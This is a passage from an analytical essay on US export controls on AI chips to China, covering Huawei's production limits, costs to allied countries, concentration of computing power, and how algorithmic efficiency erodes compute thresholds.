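Critics say that controls force Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and so to fund the industry that will make the controls useless. The controls do increase demand for Chinese chips, as the competition for SMIC's 7 nm capacity shows. But China's government set up its national chip fund in 2014, years before the controls, and it sometimes discourages purchases that the US allows. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop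 buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Selling more chips to China might therefore slow its industry less than the critics expect.

Production is growing from a low base. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C accelerators in 2026. Kessler's figure was an estimate from an official with an interest in showing that the controls worked, and Huawei's was a plan, so neither is a count of finished chips.

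Even the larger figure, 600,000 910Cs, equals only about 470,000 H100s at the speed SemiAnalysis gives for the 910C. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, which supplies Google's processors, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone. SemiAnalysis judged in 2025 that HBM would limit Huawei's output more than processors would. The United States had restricted sales of HBM to China in December 2024, in rules that also tightened controls on chipmaking equipment (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024).

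The evidence so far favours the defenders of the controls, but only as long as the restrictions on equipment and memory hold. Controls on finished chips increase what Chinese companies will pay for local ones, while controls on equipment and memory limit how many SMIC and Huawei can make. Keeping only the controls on finished chips would largely produce the result that the critics predict.

#### What it costs allies

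The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 is the critics' main example. It placed dozens of countries, including India, Israel and Poland, in a middle tier with national limits on computing power (Hughes Hubbard & Reed, *Navigating New US AI Controls*, 2025). SIA (2025), the American chip industry's trade association, complained that the rule affected ordinary computing products as well as the frontier systems it was supposed to target.

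The November 2026 rule formally repeals that system, and most countries no longer face quotas. But it still puts some foreign companies at a disadvantage. Holland & Knight says that Israeli designers of advanced chips can't qualify as authorised, and that those without approved status will face immediate disruption. In Malaysia, a local cloud company needs a licence for the same chips that an American competitor can import by filing reports. This difference is defensible as a precaution against diversion, but it gives American companies a commercial advantage that the Malaysian government has reason to resent.

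#### Who gains power

Licences and reporting duties favour companies with large legal departments, and the exemption for American buyers favours the largest owners of chips. The five largest owners' share of AI computing power rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. The controls probably weren't the main cause, since those companies were also spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and the government never enforced the Diffusion Rule's quotas.

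Defenders are right that a few large owners are easier to supervise, but supervision requires a government willing to oppose them. According to Eastland, Nvidia helped defeat a 2025 proposal that would have given American customers first claim on its chips. As a government's AI policy becomes more dependent on a handful of companies, those companies can ask for more in return.

#### Better algorithms

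Researchers at Epoch estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. A limit on chips therefore prevents less each year.

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which have the same processing performance as H100s. That is 2.7 times the November threshold, so the rule would now cover a company renting such a cluster abroad. But the training took only about 2.8 million chip-hours. A company that rented 758 H100s, just under the threshold, could repeat it in about five months without a licence, even without better methods.

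Defenders answer that the leading companies also use better algorithms, and apply them to far more chips, so a control can preserve a lead even though it can't keep any one capability out of reach. Serving a model to millions of users also takes a lot of computing power, however the company obtained the model. Both replies are good if the aim is to stay ahead of China, but they are less useful to a government that wants to stop anyone from building a particular dangerous system. If progress continued at the same pace, that government would have to lower the threshold from 760 H100s to about 34 within three years, and 34 H100s fit in five ordinary servers.
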